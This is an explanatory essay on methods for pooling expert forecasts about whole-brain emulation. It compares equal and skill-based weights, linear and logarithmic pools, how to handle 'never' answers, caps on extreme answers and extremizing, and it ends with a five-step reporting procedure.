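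Researchers also have to keep people's own forecasts separate from their predictions of their peers' views. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a panel of AI experts, after readers noticed an error involving a question of the second kind.

### The case for equal weights

In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between groups did. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, while the choice of group made a difference of at most 0.18 standard deviations.

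Better forecasters should still get more weight if we know who they are, but we have to estimate this from their past scores, and the estimate has errors of its own. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and that the average squared error is 1 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If the first gets a share *w* of the weight, the average squared error of the combined forecast is

*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 1.5.

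The best choice is *w* = 0.6, which gives an error of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the forecasters' skill perfectly would reduce the error by only 4%. The table shows roughly what happens if we estimate *w* from each forecaster's past errors, assuming those errors follow a bell curve.

| How the weights are chosen | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Estimated from 5 scored questions each | 0.70 |
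| Estimated from 23 scored questions each | 0.625 |
| Estimated from 100 scored questions each | 0.606 |
| Equal weights | 0.625 |
| Perfect knowledge of each forecaster's skill | 0.60 |

When two forecasters have each answered only five scored questions, giving more weight to the one with the better score makes their combined forecast worse than weighting them equally. The two methods break even at about 23 questions each, and hardly anyone has made that many scoreable predictions about brain emulation.

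Cooke's method has the same weakness. Luck alone spreads the scores of perfectly calibrated experts roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If two such experts take the test, one will score at least three times as high as the other about a third of the time.

Equal weighting works less well when forecasters differ greatly in skill and have answered many questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. A team of the ten best AI systems finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 systems, weighted equally, finished 12.08 points behind.

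Giving every expert equal weight can also favor some views over others. If a survey includes ten people from one laboratory who share data and assumptions, that laboratory's view gets ten votes. Weighting groups equally avoids this, but someone has to decide how to group the experts.

### An order of checks

These checks start with the ones that need the least guesswork about people:

1. **Match the target.** Set aside any forecast that answers a different question, such as a date for human-level machines when the question is about brain emulation.
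2. **Judge the argument where there is one.** If a forecaster has published the reasoning and data, check those, and ignore who the forecaster is and what they stand to gain.
3. **Look for duplicates.** Count people who rely on the same data or come from the same small community as one group, and give the groups equal weight to begin with.
4. **Ask whether they would have said it anyway.** Where a forecast rests on someone's word, discount it if they would probably have said the same thing had it been false. Apply this to sceptics as strictly as to founders, and move back towards your earlier estimate, never past it.
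5. **Use expertise for the parts.** Give specialists extra weight on the steps they work on, such as scanning or plasticity, and not automatically on the final date.
6. **Use scores only when there are enough of them.** Look for at least 20 or so questions that are similar to the target and on which the rival forecasters disagreed. Test questions like Cooke's can help to fill the gap.
7. **Limit the differences.** Unless someone has a long record of scored forecasts, don't count any group more than about three times as heavily as another. The exact limit is arbitrary, so repeat the calculation with equal weights, and if the answer changes a lot, report both results.

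## How to combine "never" and "soon" into one forecast

After deciding which experts to count and how much weight to give each, a forecaster still has to combine their answers into one forecast. Simply averaging the dates doesn't work if even one expert says "never".

### Why averaging dates fails

Suppose five neuroscientists say when they expect the first emulation of a human brain, and answer 2040, 2060, 2100, 2200 and "never". The average depends on what we do with "never":

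| Treatment of "never" | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 2100 | 2080 |
| Count it as later than any date | None | 2100 |
| Enter it as the year 3000 | 2280 | 2100 |
| Enter it as the year 10,000 | 3680 | 2100 |

Leaving out "never", as Müller and Bostrom did in their averages, discards the most sceptical answer. Replacing it with a very late year makes the mean depend on which year is chosen. The median is more stable because it depends only on the order of the answers, but it doesn't give a date if most people say "never". If three of the five had said so, the group would have no median date, even if the other two agreed on 2040.

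Averaging dates can mislead even when every expert gives a date. If one expert is sure that the first artificial brain will be built in 2040 and another is sure of 2200, the mean is 2120, a year that both experts rule out.

Averaging the experts' probabilities for a fixed year works better. If we treat the five answers as certainties, one expert in five expects an emulation by 2040, two by 2060, three by 2100 and four by 2200. The combined forecast for those years is therefore 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and it stays at 80% after 2200. This method can include "never", which accounts for the remaining 20%. Experts are seldom certain, so a better survey asks each of them for probabilities.

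### Two ways to average probabilities

The linear pool is the ordinary weighted average. If expert *i* gives the event a probability *p*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability is

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The combined probability *p* is the one for which

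ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁ ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) + … + *w*ₙ ln(*p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)).

Linear and logarithmic pooling can give very different answers. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%. The linear pool is 25% and the logarithmic pool is about 3%.

Now suppose five experts estimate the chance of a human brain emulation by 2100:

| Expert | Probability | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
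|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1% | 0.001 | −6.91 |
| Ben | 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| Chen | 40% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| Dina | 70% | 2.33 | 0.85 |
| Emil | 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| Average | 43% | | −1.14 |

The linear pool is 43%. An average logarithm of −1.14 corresponds to odds of 0.32, so the logarithmic pool is 24%. Most of the gap comes from Ana, as we can see by changing her answer and leaving the others alone:

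| Ana's forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 24% |
| 0.001% | 43% | 11% |
| 0% | 43% | 0% |

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity in favour of the logarithmic pool. Going from 1% to 0.001% takes evidence about a thousand times as strong. If Ana has such evidence, the combined forecast should move, but with the linear pool it hardly changes.

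But probably no one has evidence of that kind about brain emulation. To check whether Ana's forecasts of 0.001% are well calibrated, we would need hundreds of thousands of them. If she wrote 0.001% only because she wanted a very small number, and might as easily have written 1%, her choice between the two changes the logarithmic pool's forecast by a factor of three.

### Zeros, caps and medians

An answer of exactly 0% is worse because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. One expert who gives that answer forces the logarithmic pool to zero, however small that expert's weight. If another expert answers 100%, the pool is undefined, and surveys about artificial brains collect both answers.

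One remedy is to limit extreme answers, for example by raising anything below 1% to 1% and lowering anything above 99% to 99%. This is reasonable because a probability of zero means no evidence could change the expert's mind, and even someone who believes they have proved emulation impossible should allow for a mistake in the proof.

The choice of cap can largely determine the result. If Ana says 0%, a lower cap of 1% gives a logarithmic pool of 34%, a cap of 0.1% gives 24% and a cap of 0.01% gives 17%. Each tenfold cut in the cap divides the pooled odds by 10ˢ, where *s* is the share of the total weight given to people who answered zero. That factor is about 1.6 if one expert in five answers zero, and would be about 2.6 for the 41% who said "never" at AI@50. Anyone who uses a cap should therefore choose it before seeing the answers.

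The median and the trimmed mean avoid the problem. The median of the five forecasts is 40%, and so is the mean after dropping the highest and lowest. Both stay at 40% whether Ana says 1% or zero. The median also did well in the 2022 forecasting tournament.

The median is less suitable when opinion has split into two camps. Suppose 51 experts say 10% and 49 say 75%. The median is 10%, but if two experts switch from 10% to 75%, it jumps to 75%, while the linear pool moves only from 42% to 43%. A trimmed mean has a different weakness, because it discards the forecasts at the two ends, which on this subject are "never" and "soon".

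Medians also may not add up to 100%. If three experts each put 80% on a different one of "by 2100", "after 2100" and "never", and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to only 30%. The gap is usually smaller. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median probabilities for four outcomes, covering what the first digital mind will be and the possibility that there will never be one, add up to 95%.

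### Asking whether and when separately

A survey can avoid most of the difficulty with "never" by asking each expert how likely the event is to ever happen and, if it does happen, when. The first answer is the ceiling *c* of the expert's curve, and the second is the conditional timeline *G*. Multiplying them gives the full forecast.

| Expert | Ever | By 2100, if ever | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
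| Optimist | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Doubter | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Sceptic | 0% | — | 0% |
| Linear pool | 60% | 75% | 45% |

The 60% and the 45% are simple averages of their columns. The 75% is 45% divided by 60%, and it differs a little from the average of 95% and 50%, which is 72.5%. In general, the pooled conditional timeline is

*G*(*t*) = (*w*₁*c*₁*G*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ*G*ₙ(*t*)) / (*w*₁*c*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ).

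An expert's influence on the timing forecast is therefore proportional to their weight times their probability that emulation ever happens. Here the optimist has five-ninths of the influence, the doubter has four-ninths, and the sceptic has none, because the sceptic only lowers the chance that emulation ever happens. The figure "75% by 2100, if ever" reflects only the opinions of people who think emulation is possible, so it should always appear next to the 60% chance that emulation ever happens.

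The right order is to multiply each expert's answers first and then average the results. Suppose one expert gives a 100% chance that artificial brains will ever be built and a 95% chance that they will be built by 2100 if they ever are, while another gives 10% and 5%. Their full forecasts for 2100 are 95% and 0.5%, which average about 48%. Averaging the answers to each question first gives 55% and 50%, which multiply to 27.5%. That figure is wrong because it counts the near-sceptic's late date as much as the optimist's early one.

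The split is even more useful with the logarithmic pool, which can turn a disagreement about dates into a probability of never. With more than two outcomes, this pool takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Consider two experts who both give "never" 50%:

| Outcome | Expert who expects it early | Expert who expects it late | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
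|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 49% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| After 2100 | 1% | 49% | 11% | 25% |
| Never | 50% | 50% | 78% | 50% |

Each expert has almost ruled out the other's dates, so the logarithmic pool gives both periods a low probability. The rest goes to "never", although neither expert thought "never" more likely than not. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) shows the same effect with forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we apply the logarithmic pool first to "ever" and "never", and then to the timing, "never" stays at 50% and each period gets 25%.

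Splitting the questions does not get rid of zeros. For the optimist, the doubter and the sceptic, the logarithmic pool for "ever" is undefined, because one says 100% and another says 0%. Capping the forecasts at 1% and 99% gives 61%. This is almost the same as the linear pool only because the two extreme forecasts happen to cancel out.

### What each method preserves

Statisticians have argued about these methods for decades. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed a literature that was already large. Much of the argument is about which properties a combined forecast should have.

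If all the experts give an event the same probability, it seems reasonable for the combined forecast to give it that probability too. It also seems reasonable for the combined probability of an event to depend only on the probabilities the experts gave that event, and not on how they divided up the alternatives. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a theorem from the early 1980s that only linear pools have both properties. The logarithmic pool has neither, as the 78% in the table above shows.

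The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. It gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after we combine the experts' forecasts. Suppose one expert gives human emulation an 80% chance of being feasible and another gives it 20%. Researchers then build a worm emulation that learns. Both experts agree this result is twice as likely if human emulation is feasible as if it is not, so each doubles their odds.

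| Method | Update first, then pool | Pool first, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 67% | 67% |
| Linear pool | 61% | 67% |

Elkin and Pettigrew argue that experts should not keep equal weights in a linear pool once the evidence is in, because one of them expected it more than the other did. With equal weights, the result depends on whether the forecasts are pooled before or after they are updated on the evidence, which looks like a serious defect. Suppose the worm result had a 60% chance if human emulation is feasible and a 30% chance if it isn't. The optimistic expert then gave it a 54% chance and the pessimistic one 36%. Adjusting their weights in that proportion, to 60% and 40%, raises the linear pool from 61% to 67%, which matches the result of pooling first. The same adjustment reduces the weight of forecasters whose predicted dates have passed.

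No formula for combining forecasts can have every attractive property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that a method cannot both be externally Bayesian and give the same result whether we add up the probabilities of separate outcomes before or after pooling. It also reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, thought critics made too much of such inconsistencies. A combined forecast is not any one person's belief, so it need not be consistent in the same way.

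When a forecast is built up from parts, as Sandberg's was, the result also depends on whether we average the experts' probabilities before or after multiplying them. Suppose one expert thinks scanning and neuroscience each have a 90% chance of being ready by 2050, another gives each of them 10%, and both treat the two as independent. The first expert then gives an 81% chance that both will be ready and the second gives 1%, which average 41%. But if we first average the experts' views on each part, we get 50% for scanning and 50% for neuroscience, which multiply to 25%. The 41% is right if one of the experts has the correct overall view and we don't know which, and the 25% is right if an expert's mistakes about scanning are unrelated to their mistakes about neuroscience.

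That suggests choosing between the pools by asking why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a person who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert has the right theory, and each is equally likely to have it, the rules of probability give the linear pool's 5.5%, not the logarithmic pool's 3.2%.

If Nicolelis is right that no algorithm can describe a brain, the chance of emulating one on a digital computer is zero. If he is wrong, it might be 50% by 2100. Someone who gives his theory a 10% chance should put the overall chance at 0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 50% = 45%. A logarithmic pool that gave his forecast the same 10% weight would produce an overall chance of zero.

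The logarithmic pool makes more sense when experts accept the same theory but have seen different evidence. Two microscopists, for example, might disagree because they have tested different scanning methods. One can also use a logarithmic pool within each school of thought and a linear pool across the schools.

### Shared evidence and more extreme forecasts

Both pools can understate confidence when experts know different things. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and then learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of the same dose. The colleague's opinion ought to make the doctor more confident, but any average of the two numbers is below 97%.

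Whether the combined forecast should be more extreme than its parts depends on how much evidence the experts share. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so an observer should give a 2/3 probability that the two-headed coin was drawn. If two observers both report 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they saw different flips of the same coin, it has landed heads twice, and the combined probability is 4/5. The reports are identical in both cases, so nobody could choose between 2/3 and 4/5 from the forecasts alone.

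Forecasters call the correction extremizing. If *o* is the pooled odds and *o*₀ is the odds before anyone had seen evidence, the adjusted odds are

*o*₀ × (*o*/*o*₀)ᵃ,

where *a* is at least 1. In the coin example *o*₀ is 1 and *o* is 2. Observers who saw the same flip need *a* = 1, and observers who saw different flips need *a* = 2, which gives odds of 4, or 4/5.

Satopää and colleagues also modelled a group of *N* forecasters in which each pair has a fraction *λ* of its evidence in common. Their model measures forecasts on a scale similar to the logarithm of the odds. If each person has only a small part of all the relevant evidence, the typical correction is to multiply the average by about

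*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*λ*).

For ten forecasters, this gives:

| Evidence that each pair shares | Multiply the average by |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| All | 1 |

Even a modest overlap in the forecasters' sources removes most of the correction. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise recommends extremizing only a little when forecasters work closely together and a lot when their sources are very different.

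Experts on brain emulation read about the same worm, fly and mouse experiments, and some of their estimates have a common origin. For example, Schons helped to lead the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, so that report and Schons's essay are not two independent sources. Shared sources also affect a plain average. If nine people take 60% from the same model and a tenth person independently arrives at 10%, averaging over people gives 55%, while averaging over the two sources gives 35%.

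Extremizing has worked well on short-term questions. In 2014, Satopää, Tetlock and others compared ways to combine forecasts from more than 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. Averaging the logarithms of the odds beat averaging the probabilities, and extremizing the result did better still. The evidence is more mixed for 847 settled questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. Averaging the logarithms of the odds was again slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities, but extremizing with *a* = 2.5 barely changed one standard score and made another worse.

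A more basic obstacle for artificial brains is that nobody agrees on *o*₀. The logarithmic pool of the five experts' forecasts is 24%, and the effect of extremizing it with *a* = 2 depends on the starting probability. If that was 50%, the experts' evidence counts against an emulation by 2100, and extremizing lowers the forecast to 9%. If it was 10%, the same evidence counts in favour, and extremizing raises the forecast to 48%. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows that, under certain assumptions, extremizing is substantially better than averaging if the person combining the forecasts knows the starting probability, but nobody knows it here. Satopää and colleagues' model starts from 50% and assumes that each forecaster is calibrated. If the experts are overconfident, as Tetlock's political experts were, extremizing makes the error worse.

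Weather forecasters have a related method for whole curves. A linear pool of several well-calibrated forecasts is usually too spread out. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) corrects this by passing the pooled curve through another curve with two adjustable numbers, and *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the correction to forecasts of when a weather event will happen. But meteorologists set the two numbers using past forecasts and outcomes, and there are no past brain emulations. The correction can also change the probability of "never". With both numbers set to 2, a 60% chance that emulation ever happens would become 65%. It therefore seems safer to use the uncorrected linear pool, even though it may be somewhat too spread out.

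### When one number is not enough

Pooling forecasts of different targets gives a meaningless number. When experts forecast the same target but disagree about theory, the pooled number is meaningful but can hide how they are divided. The neuroscientists' median of 41% for decoding memories from a preserved brain falls between two clusters of answers. The disagreement seems to be partly about theory. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that people who thought a memory could in principle be read from a snapshot of a brain's structure tended to give higher estimates, with a correlation of 0.47. Many of the neuroscientists lean one way or the other, which a funder who sees only the 41% could mistake for general uncertainty. An experiment that tested the theory could change the forecast a lot.

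*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a paper on river restoration, similarly suggests that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought, and that it may be best to work out what follows from each view instead of combining them. Sarma and colleagues say that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and that this matters more than reaching a consensus. They would use forecasts of human-level AI to choose scenarios worth preparing for, much as military planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing how likely it is.

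Elkin and Pettigrew consider going further and reporting the experts' probabilities as a set, with no average. For the optimist, the doubter and the sceptic, the forecast for 2100 would be "95%, 40% or 0%". This satisfies every property on their list, including the ones that no single number can satisfy together. But a set can't give some experts more weight than others. One crank who says 99% and another who says 1% would widen the range so much that the reader would learn almost nothing from it, however many careful experts agreed on 40%.

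A compromise is to report each school of thought with its own forecast, and then show how the pool changes with the weights. Suppose the optimist, the doubter and the sceptic each represent a school:

| School of thought | Ever | By 2100 | Result that would count most against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good scan contains nearly all we need | 100% | 95% | A fully mapped and recorded worm that nobody can emulate |
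| Important biology is still unknown | 80% | 40% | An accurate fly or fish emulation by 2034 |
| No algorithm can describe a brain | 0% | 0% | A working emulation of any animal that learns |

The probabilities are invented. The last column is useful even to someone who rejects all of them, because it says which experiments to watch. Doubling the weight of each school in turn gives:

| Weights | Ever | By 2100 |
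|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | 45% |
| Double for "a good scan" | 70% | 58% |
| Double for "unknown biology" | 65% | 44% |
| Double for "no algorithm" | 45% | 34% |

Decision-makers may still need a single number, but often they only need to know whether it is above or below a threshold. Suppose a foundation would pay for a brain-mapping project if the chance of an emulation by 2100 were above 30%. All four sets of weights put the chance above 30%, so the foundation doesn't need to choose among them. If its threshold were 50%, the decision would depend on the weights, and the foundation would do better to pay first for an experiment that could help show which school is right.

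### A procedure

1. Fix the target. Say which of the three targets the forecast is about, what would count as success, and whether experts should allow for wars and bans. In a 2011 survey that Müller and Bostrom describe, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, but respondents had to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress. Someone who gave such a catastrophe a 20% chance of happening first would have to cut the 50% to about 40%.

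2. Ask "whether" and "when" separately. Ask each expert for the probability that it will ever happen, and then for the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% sure, assuming that it does. Ask anyone who answers 0% whether they mean zero or just a very small chance. Ask everyone else what accounts for the part they assign to never.

3. Pool the full forecasts. Multiply each expert's answers to get a full curve, combine experts who rely on the same evidence, and take the linear pool for each year. If the experts have seen different evidence, calculate the logarithmic pool as well, with a cap chosen in advance. A large gap between the two usually means that a few extreme answers are having a big effect, and those experts' reasons deserve a closer look.

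4. Vary the weights. Start with equal weights for each school of thought, then double each school's weight in turn. Leave out any expert whose answer moves the result by more than a few points, and see what happens.

5. Publish the spread. Give the probability of never next to every date, the lowest and highest results from step 4, and each school's own forecast with the number of experts behind it. Readers who disagree with the weights can then put in their own.
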